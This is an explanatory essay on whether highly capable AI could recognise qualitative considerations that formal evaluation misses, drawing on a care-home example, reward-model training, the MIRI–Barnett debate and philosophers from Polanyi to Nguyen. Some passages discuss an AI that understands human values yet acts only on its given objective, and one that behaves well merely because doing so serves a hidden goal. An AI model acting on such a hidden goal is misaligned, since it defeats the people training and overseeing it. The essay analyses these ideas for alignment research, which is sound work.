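# Whether highly capable AI could recognise qualitative and subjective considerations that formal evaluation misses

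## What the question asks

Formal evaluation is any fixed procedure that scores an outcome or a system, such as a written objective, a metric, a test, a rubric or a trained scorer. Hospitals, governments and AI developers depend on such procedures, all of which leave out some of what people care about. Much of what they omit is qualitative considerations, which are reasons that matter to a decision but have no agreed scale or rule, such as humiliation or attachment to a home. The question is whether an AI system more capable than people would recognise those considerations anyway. It is part of the wider problem of AI alignment, the effort to build systems that do what people mean and not merely what they typed. The answer depends a good deal on what "recognise" means.

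Suppose a family asks an AI system to choose a care home for an elderly woman. The system scores each home on cost, medical risk and travel time for the relatives, and picks the one with the best total. That home is cheap, safe and close. But it is in the building where her husband died, and she dreads the place. Moving there would also end her daily breakfast with a friend, and the staff talk to residents as if to small children. The runner-up costs a little more and is further from the family, but has none of these drawbacks. The system added the scores correctly, yet most people who heard the whole story would probably say that it chose badly.

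### What the score leaves out

The breakfast is a qualitative consideration in the basic sense that its relevance depends on context. The friend is most of this woman's social life, but another resident might find company at breakfast the worst part of the day. No single value for breakfast company would be right for both of them. Beltoft and Galke (2025) defend interview-based and observational research on similar grounds in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*. They argue that numbers often fail to capture the context, meaning and lived experience that such research studies.

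Her dread is also experiential, because part of what matters is what it is like for her to walk through that door. The sentence "she dreads the building" does not specify how bad that is.

The way the staff talk to her is value-laden, because the hard part is deciding how much it should count. Suppose she has dementia and no longer notices the tone. Some people would say no harm remains, while others would say the staff still wrong her. More facts about her state of mind wouldn't settle that disagreement, or how much extra medical risk the family should accept for a home with politer staff.

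A single consideration can be all of these at once. The dread also depends on context, because a stranger would not feel it in that lobby, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Where formal evaluation runs out

The score could omit something for several different reasons, and the remedies differ.

One limit is specification. A specification is a written statement of what a system is to achieve, exact enough for a machine to optimise. Respectful speech is hard to specify in this way. A rule to use surnames offends the resident who has been Peggy for eighty years, and a rule to use the name she prefers still permits a sing-song voice. Quanta Magazine's 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture. He rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper,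 so the machine learned to drive backwards. He could have fixed that with one more line, but there is no obvious end to the fixes needed for respect, or for truthfulness, which is the column's own example. People want an assistant to be truthful except where tact, privacy or somebody's safety calls for holding back, and nobody has a full list of the exceptions.

The friendship poses a different difficulty because it is hard to measure. "Keep her within reach of her friend" is easy to write down, and a machine could optimise for it, but no data field records who eats with whom. A night nurse may know about the breakfasts but never have had a reason to record them. Beltoft and Galke raise the same worry about language models' training text, which they say is less likely to include people whose knowledge is mainly spoken or local, and may misdescribe those it does include.

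Formal evaluation can also mean, more narrowly, scoring by a test or grader, and some considerations get no such score. Suppose the woman tells the system about her dread, and the system mentions it in its recommendation. There is no answer key to show whether it gave the dread the right weight. Test designers have good practical reasons to prefer tasks that a machine can mark, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this biases AI benchmarks towards cut-and-dried tasks and away from messy real work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The lack of a score for a skill is therefore weak evidence about whether AI has that skill.

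These are all limits of procedures, and they don't automatically carry over to whoever uses them. A daughter who fills in a spreadsheet of fees and fall rates still knows about the breakfasts. Most of the disagreement is about the separate question of whether an AI system can also know more than its scoring procedure records.

### Four senses of "recognise"

In the care-home case, "the system recognises her dread" could mean any of the following:

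- It detects the dread, that is, picks it out. Somewhere in two hundred pages of notes and family emails is a line saying that she goes silent whenever the car passes that building, and the system flags it. Researchers test a close relative of this skill, moral sensitivity, which is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.
- It understands the dread, that is, can explain why it matters. A system that understands could say that a room in another wing probably wouldn't help, and that the dread is a reason against this building and no reason against care homes in general.
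- It appreciates the dread, that is, knows what it is like from the inside.
- It acts on the dread, that is, lets it guide conduct. The system ranks the runner-up first, or stops and asks the woman before it ranks anything.

People often do some of these without the others. A salesman for the top-scoring home might notice the dread and understand it well enough to steer the tour away from the wrong corridor, yet not count it as a reason against selling her the room. A nurse may seat the two friends together every morning without ever asking herself why it matters.

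Something similar seems to happen with current models. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay by a professor of entrepreneurship, describes early trials of Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. He asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it engaging. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once he complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Apparently, it could act on a consideration that it had failed to detect unaided. This is one person's informal trial, though, and he says he can't always tell a weakness of the model from a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

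The senses need to be kept apart because an objection to one may not apply to the others. Beltoft and Galke say that language models are not agents with lived experience or emotional investment. If that is right, a model doesn't appreciate the woman's dread, but it could still find the line about the car and recommend the right home. Beltoft and Galke themselves propose AI tools that would identify recurring themes across dozens of interviews, which is detection, and they attribute present shortcomings to design choices rather than to anything inherent in AI. They also make the stronger claim that a model's apparent insights are simulations without grounding, which, if true, would count against understanding as well. How far understanding depends on appreciation is disputed, and someone who thinks that explaining dread requires having felt it will not accept that the senses separate this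 neatly.

The same caution applies to good results. A model that writes a perceptive paragraph about widowhood has given some evidence that it can detect and understand such considerations, but very little about which home it would pick if it had to meet a cost target.

### How a language model gets its training

Most of the systems at issue are language models, and a developer trains one in two broad stages.

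In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text from the internet, academic writing, news and social media, and the model predicts, fragment by fragment, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the text that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The model also has to predict passages about dignity and dread in memoirs, novels and complaints about care homes, though nobody labels them as such.

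In the second stage, the model produces answers, something scores them, and reinforcement learning (a family of methods for making high-scoring behaviour more likely) adjusts the model. The scores can come from people. In an early case that Quanta Magazine describes, researchers taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of the attempts and asking which looked best, so nobody had to define a good backflip.

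People are slow and expensive, so developers commonly collect a limited number of such comparisons and train a reward model on them. A reward model is a trained scorer whose output trains another model. In the usual version it gives each answer a number, r, and the developer fits those numbers to the human choices using the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula implies that people would prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point gap implies about 88%. The reward model outputs a single number for each answer, which doesn't include the raters' reasons.

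Scores can also come from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points attached, or from a model judge, which is a language model that grades the output of other models, often using a rubric. Software can often check programs and solutions to mathematical problems directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

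Each of these scores is itself a formal evaluation, with the same limits. A rubric for care advice might award points for covering fees, risks and the resident's wishes, and a hurried rater might never notice that the answer talks about the woman as though she were a child. But a person comparing two answers can respond to things that nobody wrote into a rubric. The writer Brian Christian, whom the Quanta column quotes, thinks it is not a big step from backflips to something as nebulous as kindness. The columnist thinks this underestimates the problem, since kindness depends on context in a way that backflips do not. Both could be partly right, because comparisons may convey a lot about kindness in the situations that raters see but much less about it in other situations.

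### How capable systems are in late 2026

AI capability is high and very uneven. The One Useful Thing essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is almost there, with gaps around taste and judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In its breakdown by kind of task, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment,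 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation nonprofit METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's account of that work, METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

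"Above human capability" is already true in some fields and hypothetical in others. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago. In mathematics, *AI #196*, a newsletter by the commentator thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That report needs confirmation, and it concerns a field where checking is mechanical. A system that outdoes people across the board remains a forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes prominent researchers who think it could arrive within a year or so, and notes that many premises of their arguments are hotly contested. The most influential new evidence in the article, an earlier METR report, put the pace of AI development at Anthropic at very roughly twice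 that of previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It follows almost directly from this definition that a superintelligence detects and explains the woman's dread at least as well as her family does, unless reading another person's distress falls outside the domains of interest. The question is therefore only worth asking about a system that its developers would call superhuman on the evidence they can collect, which comes mostly from things they know how to score. Such a system might also have acquired abilities they don't know how to score, or it might be brilliant at mathematics and still miss the woman's distress.

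## The case that recognition comes with capability

Some people think that a sufficiently capable system could hardly miss the woman's distress, whatever its developers chose to measure. Their main argument has four steps:

1. What people care about is a fact about the world that affects what they say and do. The woman's dread is the reason she goes silent in the car and the reason her daughter mentions it in an email.
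2. A system that predicts people well must represent what they care about, in the sense that something inside the system has to vary with it.
3. A more capable system predicts better.
4. So a sufficiently capable system will represent considerations that no metric lists.

Anyone who denied the first step would have to hold that her dread makes no difference to anything she does. The step doesn't require dignity or loyalty to be real in any deep sense. An atheist can use facts about other people's faith to predict who will be in church on Sunday.

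The second step depends on how training works. For each fragment of text, the training algorithm computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next. Suppose the daughter's email reads "We drove past the old place again and Mum went", and the next word is "quiet". A model that has missed the dread might give "quiet" a probability of 5%, for a loss of about 3.0. A model that has connected the building with the husband's death, which the daughter mentioned two paragraphs earlier, might give it 60%, for a loss of about 0.5. Training pushes the model towards the lower loss, and so towards sensitivity to the dread, even though nobody has listed dread as a consideration.

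"Must" is a little too strong, because a model could get this email right with a crude association between dead husbands and silence. But that association fails on the widow who chatters nervously as the car goes by, and on the one who asks her son to drive past every Sunday because she feels close to her husband there. It seems a reasonable bet, though unproven, that over billions of such passages a model can keep lowering its loss only by forming something that functions as a concept of dread.

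The third step is weaker, because developers would call a system superhuman mainly for its performance on tasks they know how to score.

If the argument works, it shows that the system would detect the dread and probably understand a good deal about it, since knowing why the dread matters helps predict what she would say about a room in another wing. It doesn't show that the system would appreciate the dread or act on it.

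### Learning without a written list

A second argument starts from the fact that AI systems can learn distinctions nobody has written down. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes an analogy from the 2017 technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in photographs, but a system can learn to identify them from examples. MIRI suggested that a system might learn complex human intentions in the same way. Respectful speech looks like a good candidate because most people can give examples of it, even though it is hard to specify.

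Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences between options, and argues that people can't list their own. Someone buying a household product might weigh its price, safety, beauty and bulk, plus a wish to support the seller. Even if the buyer used only 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant the product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. People also rely on many values without being aware of them. Heylighen accepts that programs may come to make better decisions than people, but only if developers give up programming values explicitly.

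In his account, language models manage without explicit values because they don't have to score every possible answer. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many for any computer to score. A model instead produces continuations that resemble what people have written in similar contexts, and what people wrote already reflects what mattered to them. Values, on this view, act as filters for relevance. A care-home file contains thousands of facts, and to give useful advice a model has to recognise that the silence in the car matters more than the make of the car. It is hard to see how a model could do that reliably without having absorbed a lot of what people care about.

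Heylighen gives an easier example. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong". He infers that language models give ethical answers by default, because authors usually write what their readers find acceptable. This seems too generous, since the internet also contains a great deal of cruelty, and a good predictor has to be able to continue that too. But the objection mainly weakens claims about how models behave, not claims about what they can recognise, because a model needs detailed knowledge of what humiliates people to predict what a bully will write next.

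He also limits the claim. He thinks the values a model absorbs are complex enough for most common situations that people have discussed in text. These include moving a widow into care, but may not include an attachment that few people have described.

### The dispute over the genie

Much of the argument about what advanced AI would understand goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her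 neck.

Yudkowsky then lists what the wish left out. The son wants his mother healthy as well as alive, and would rather she were led out by a fireman than seized by a monster and left traumatised. He wouldn't want her safe on a desert island, away from everyone she knows. He would also like the dog to survive. Several of these are qualitative considerations, and the list has no obvious end. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

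When language models turned out to be good at common sense, some people cited the story as a failed prediction. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note he added in May 2024. He pointed out that the pump is not an AI and said the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements. That length matters because a developer has to get something equally complex into an AI's goals. He denied ever arguing that a superintelligence would fail to predict or understand human values. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. The story can be read that way, but Yudkowsky does not claim anywhere in the 2007 text that a superintelligence would be obtuse.

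Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had addressed the confusion in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In the passages that Barnett quotes, Bensinger argues that programmers have to give an AI its first objective while their understanding of human values is poor. The system may later become clever enough to understand those values fully, but it still acts on the objective they gave it. Telling it to adopt people's real values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because programmers would face the same difficulty in writing that instruction in code. Bensinger's genie is, if anything, too obedient to its exact objective. A superhuman version of the care-home system might know all about the dread and still choose the cheap home, because its objective leaves the dread out.

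In October 2023, Barnett argued that this debate had run together three things:

- An AI understands human values if it knows what people would judge good or bad.
- People have specified human values if they have a function they can actually use, one that tells them how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent.
- An AI cares about human values if it pursues them.

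Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding and had always thought it would be hard to make one care. But he argued that they had also expected specification to be hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic fictional picture of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he cares about.

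Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made specification easier than this. In his view, a user could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer nearly as good as an average person's. He based this on his impressions of the model and reported no systematic test, though he offered to bet on near-future systems.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He considered it straightforward to get values into a system's predictions but hard to get them into its preferences, and said the complexity of those values made the second task harder and more dangerous. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, a real improvement to a part that was never the obstacle.

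Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise, and for a while the two sides mostly argued about who had said what. One reader then summarised the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. According to the summary, the pessimists think human values take so much information to describe that nobody will get an AI to care about them by luck. Barnett thinks a very short description now exists, which is to call GPT and ask it what's good.

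A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short a description, and nobody thinks it solves any of the alignment problem. A defender replied that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow all of the system's reasoning. The defender seems right about the stranger, but somebody still has to build the rest of the system to defer to the language model's answer, and the short description doesn't explain how.

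The pessimists conceded a point about timing. Barnett quotes Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. That timing matters more here than what anyone meant in 2007. If a fair understanding of human concerns arrives well before superhuman ability, it would be surprising for a superhuman system built in the same way to lack it. A year after the post, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour, writing that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas the old thought experiments imagined AI following instructions rigidly, with bad results.

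Despite the tone of the thread, both camps accept that a sufficiently capable system could detect and understand value. Soares recalled people arguing that "of course" an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what it needed to know about value, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares. The camps disagree about whether specification has become much easier, and about how much easier specification would help with motivation.

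This agreement is some evidence for the prediction argument, though not strong evidence. The pessimists would have had a simpler case for danger if they could have claimed that advanced AI would be obtuse. But the participants share many assumptions, and in this debate "understand" often means little more than "predict". Their examples also mostly involve values that nearly everyone holds, such as not wanting one's mother to die, which are easier cases than a particular widow's breakfasts.

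### Knowing values and caring about them

One commenter on Barnett's post, defending MIRI's side, argued that an AI would learn what humans value much more easily than it would come to care about it, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about human psychology makes bad predictions, and the same flaw will probably weaken its reasoning about biochemistry and economics. But a system that gives human welfare no weight can still predict just as well. As an example, MIRI's 2017 agenda noted that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

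A critic posting as 1a3orn replied that training can penalise bad preferences as well as false beliefs. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalises bad conduct as much as a false belief. A later commenter on the same side added that the feedback becomes more detailed as training continues. A model that learned never to lie, without learning that lying to Nazis is acceptable, would lose points for that and adjust.

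The MIRI side answered with an example about diamonds. Suppose a developer wants an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe, but training produces one that wants to calculate digits of pi. If this AI believes that making diamonds will help it do so, it behaves just like the intended system and earns the same scores, so training doesn't select against it. Rewarding good conduct therefore influences conduct but can leave the reasons behind it undetermined.

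Some doubt that the line between knowing and caring is sharp in language models. Heylighen argues that these models learn knowledge and values together from the same text. VojtaKovarik, a commenter on Barnett's post who was sympathetic to MIRI, said that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the real problem was making powerful systems care robustly. Such a system would have no competing concerns, would extend its values correctly to new situations, and would keep them under far more pressure to optimise. This seems a better way to put the disagreement because it allows for degrees. He also said he would change his mind if users couldn't trick models into misbehaving, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

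### Where the argument is weakest

The idea that reality bites back also exposes a gap in the case for detection. A false belief harms a system only if it leads to an error that shows up in the data. Heylighen gives the example of crime. Statistics may show roughly when and where crimes are likely, but no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances. Likewise, if the widow had never told anyone about the building, and nobody had noticed her silence in the car, even a very intelligent reader would not find her dread in the file.

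Defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that the widow's daughter can't observe the dread directly either and has to infer it from a silence. A system that has learned from thousands of accounts of widowhood could suspect the dread from the address on the husband's death certificate, and then ask her. In that case the system lacks information, and permission to ask questions may be enough to fix that.

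Recognition is harder when a whole kind of consideration is missing from the data, either because the people who feel it rarely write or because it is part of tacit knowledge, the skilled judgement that people can't fully put into words. The system would then have little reason to ask about it. Heylighen thinks people are best placed to gather this sort of data by acting in the world on their intuitions and values, with AI and instruments in support.

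Training may also miss distinctions that leave only faint traces, because the pressure to learn a distinction depends on how often it matters. If recognising some subtle kind of slight reduces the loss by 2.5 on one fragment in ten million, it lowers the average loss by only 0.00000025, and training may well favour more useful distinctions. A defender could reply that greater capability consists largely in picking up smaller and smaller regularities. That may be true, but systems would then tend to learn the subtlest considerations last, and we still wouldn't know how capable a system would have to be to recognise them.

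The third step, from capability to better prediction, looks less certain now that many gains come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A system could improve a lot at those without getting any better at interpreting the daughter's email. Heylighen thinks extra computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as theorem proving and chess, but brings diminishing returns in areas such as societies and markets, where information is incomplete and outcomes are uncertain. He cites early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

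Defenders can still cite the commenter's point that flaws in reasoning tend to show up everywhere. A system that loses track of a long proof will probably lose track of a long family correspondence too. This is a good reason to expect a poor reasoner to be poor at reading people, but a weaker reason to expect a brilliant mathematician to be good at it. Heylighen does report that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general, and researchers can test this claim.

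Finally, a system can predict a judgement without sharing it. As the commenter hairyfigment argued under Barnett's post, developers select language models mainly for predicting human text, so a more capable model gets better at predicting what people would say but doesn't automatically care about what they value. This needn't matter much for detection and understanding, since an anthropologist can explain a taboo she doesn't share.

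But people overlook things, and a perfect predictor of their words would reproduce their oversights. If the family would have written a cheerful email in favour of the cheap home, a model that imitates them well will write the same email. Someone could instead ask the model what wiser people would say. Hairyfigment worries about such requests because examples of such people mostly don't exist, so the user has to hope the model picks the intended meaning of a word like "smarter".

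The best reply is that a model may represent more than its output shows. To predict that the woman will eat less and stop phoning after the move, it may need to represent the loss of her breakfasts, even if nobody in the family has made that connection. Another commenter argued that for GPT-4 the distinction hardly matters in practice, because its prediction is also the help the user gets. That seems right when somebody asks how the move would affect her. But if the family asks only for the cheapest safe home nearby, the model may predict the kind of answer they expect and leave out the breakfasts, even if it could have explained their importance when asked.

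## The objection that qualitative judgement cannot be reduced to rules or numbers

The prediction argument assumes that a computer could have the knowledge people have about dread or respect. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can write such knowledge down as rules or put it on a scale. Their arguments may not show that even a highly capable computer would lack it, because most of them predate language models and they differ about what rules and numbers leave out.

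### Knowledge that people cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, even a million, but usually can't say how they do it. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, he then considered the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness composes a likeness. The kit can communicate a face only because the witness can match each drawing against a remembered whole that she could not have described. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit.

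Polanyi distinguishes what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feeling in their palm. A pianist who starts attending to his fingers falters. A list of the things a person relies on therefore doesn't amount to the skill, because they help only while the person is attending to something else. Polanyi also thought that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand a rule and see how it applies. A trainee carer could memorise a manual on respectful speech and still not notice when a joke has gone too far.

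The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument about relevance in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers at the time were trying to give computers common sense in the form of facts and rules. Dreyfus gave the example of someone betting on a horse, who can usually consider only the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A programmer can add a rule about allergies, but then the program needs another rule for when allergies matter, another for recognising those situations, and so on without end.

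Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts. Their bodies, needs and practised skills already make some things stand out. Even knowing what a chair is for depends on having knees that bend the right way and living among people who sit at tables. Nobody can list this background, because a reader would already need it to interpret the list.

### Features that change sides

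Moral particularists argue that judgement resists rules because the same feature can be a reason in one case and not in another. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent of them, points out that borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from the library, I have no reason to return it to you. Other features can switch from counting for something to counting against it. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an event, but the crowd's enjoyment makes a public execution worse. In the care home, leaving the widow alone in the evening respects her privacy on most days, but it might be neglect on the anniversary of her husband's death.

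John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that what a good person knows cannot be codified in rules. However carefully someone writes the rules, he thought, applying them mechanically will sometimes give an answer that the good person can see is wrong.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a paper that applies ideas from anthropology to AI alignment, describes a case that fits this objection. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and female popes. Image models tend to show white men by default, so Google had added a hidden instruction to show diverse people, and the system applied it to every request. Showing diverse people would improve a picture of a group of doctors but is absurd in a picture of the German army in 1943.

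A better rule, such as "show diverse people except in historical scenes", would have prevented some of Google's mistakes, just as "return things to their rightful owner" handles the stolen book. But that rule would need further exceptions, because a user might want a poster for a musical that deliberately casts against history. Particularists expect the exceptions to continue indefinitely. Their opponents think the list is long but finite, or that a few features, such as cruelty, always count the same way.

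Cruelty is an awkward choice for that purpose, since "cruel" already contains a judgement. Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. "Dignified" and "brave" are also thick, whereas "good" and "wrong" evaluate without saying much about what happened. A checklist of neutral features tends to include cases that don't fit a thick concept and leave out cases that do. If the test for cruelty is "causes pain", it wrongly includes the physiotherapist and leaves out the sister who pointedly says nothing at a funeral. An inspector checking for dignity might require an aide to close the bathroom door, offer a towel and explain each step, but an aide could do all of that while chatting to a colleague as if the resident weren't there.

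McDowell thought this would happen with any such checklist. The things people call cruel may have nothing in common when described neutrally, so someone who didn't see why people care about cruelty couldn't work out which new cases were cruel. Critics in the tradition of R. M. Hare reply that a thick concept such as cruelty is only a neutral description, perhaps a complicated one, with disapproval attached.

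Even if McDowell is right, an AI system would only need to follow the evaluative point of view behind the word "cruel", without adopting it, to detect cruelty and explain it. Williams allowed that a sympathetic observer could learn to anticipate how a community uses its thick concepts without sharing its values.

### Goods with no common scale

Martha Nussbaum objects to reducing judgement to numbers. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990) she argues, following Aristotle, that good deliberation treats valuable things as different in kind, because treating them as larger or smaller amounts of one thing misdescribes them. Schmer-Galunder applies this argument to AI. She says that nobody can replace a treasured friend with another person who serves the same social function, and that a community whose obligations, memories and kinship belong to one territory cannot simply accept a different one. By the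 same reasoning, more companionship in a livelier dining room would not replace the widow's breakfast friend.

These examples show that some things are irreplaceable, which is slightly different from showing that they cannot be placed on a scale. A mother might think both her children irreplaceable and still know that one child's operation matters more today than the other's school play.

Ruth Chang offers a tighter argument. Suppose the widow is choosing between two homes. Home A has her friend, home B has the garden she has wanted all her life, and after a lot of thought she judges neither one better. Perhaps they are exactly equal. To test this, improve home A slightly by adding window boxes, and call the result A+. She prefers A+ to A. If v is a function that gives the value of each home as a number, then

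v(A) = v(B) and v(A+) > v(A) together imply v(A+) > v(B).

So if the homes were equal, the window boxes should decide the choice. But she is just as torn as before. Chang concludes that A and B were never equal but stand in a further relation, which she calls being on a par. Things on a par are still comparable, so Chang thinks we can still reason about such cases, though no single number represents them.

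There are two standard ways to resist this. One home may be slightly better, and the widow can't tell which. Or, as John Broome has argued, "better than" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that in borderline cases there is no fact about which home is better. It is hard to rule out either by asking her, since she would feel equally torn on all three accounts. Still, parity is a natural reading of how people make large choices, and a system that could not represent it would miss something many careful people believe in.

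### What a metric leaves behind

C. Thi Nguyen's argument is about institutions and doesn't depend on this metaphysics. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that data is useful because strangers can understand it, and that making it understandable to them requires removing context. For example, he writes each of his philosophy students several paragraphs of comments, which depend on their shared experience in class and on whether the student hopes to be a nurse or a journalist. He also gives a letter grade, which any administrator can average. The university's database has a box for notes, but the notes don't affect the averages that decision-makers see.

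His historical example is the hide, a unit people once used for land, equal to enough land to support an average family. To assess one, somebody had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers and what happened in a drought year. Distant officials couldn't check such judgements, and centralising states replaced hides with acres. An acre is the same size everywhere, but acreage doesn't measure whether a family could live on the land.

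Nguyen has seen the same trade-off in AI. He once asked researchers building a system to make "good art" how they had defined that term, and learned that they had used Netflix data on hours of engagement. When he objected, they said they would happily use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people with rich or half-formed values can adopt a simplified version from outside, such as a metric, without adapting it, and let it dominate their decisions. Nguyen gives the example of two friends of a relative who skipped the opera on a European holiday because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits. Before a magazine began ranking American law schools, applicants often had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools had different missions. Sociologists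 who studied the change found that most applicants came to want the highest-ranked school they could get into.

The metric also fixes the value in place. An institution needs its measure to mean the same thing in every office and every year, whereas a person's understanding of health or friendship keeps changing. Suppose an inspector scores care homes on hours of social contact. A resident may discover after six months that she wants one friend and a lot of quiet, but the home will keep organising group activities because its score still depends on hours of contact. Nguyen doesn't object to every use of numbers. Someone who counts steps for a while, then asks whether she feels any better and stops counting if she doesn't, is still deciding for herself what she values.

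Schmer-Galunder extends this to AI systems generally. She identifies three assumptions in their design, that developers can infer values from behaviour and formalise them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a value stated precisely enough is suitable to optimise. She disputes the third assumption because many values have a right amount. Courage, for example, isn't the maximum of risk-taking, so a system that pushes for ever more risk-taking will overshoot.

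Her argument against inferring values from behaviour rests on cases like the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A man bets much of his annual income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly outmatched. This looks irrational to anyone who records only the bets, but he is betting out of allegiance and to save face. She concludes that AI systems trained on behavioural data are "structurally blind" to such meaning.

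The objection seems right about a system trained on betting slips or engagement hours, but it is much less convincing about language models. Geertz had to live in Bali to learn what the bets meant, but then he wrote it down, and a model trained on his essay has more information than the bets alone provide. *Culture in the Code* is a conceptual paper and reports no tests of whether models understand such cases. It makes a better argument against optimising a proxy than against the possibility that a model could recognise what the proxy leaves out.

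In reply to Nguyen, the education writer Stephen Downes points out that the trade-off between nuance and portability holds for data aggregated from many people in many contexts. Someone who looks at one person in one context recovers the nuance, and an AI system advising a single family could do the same. Nguyen's observation that thousands of written comments are almost useless to an administrator also applies to a reader with limited time, whereas a language model can read them all. The context would still be lost if the administrator then asked the model to turn the comments into a league table.

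### Why a trained network is not a rulebook

The main reply to Polanyi, Dreyfus and the particularists is that they showed some judgement can't be written down as rules, but developers of language models don't try to write it down. The model learns from examples instead, as in MIRI's analogy of the cat photographs. The computer follows exact rules when it multiplies the model's internal numbers, but those aren't rules about respect, just as the laws governing a nurse's neurons aren't a code of bedside manner.

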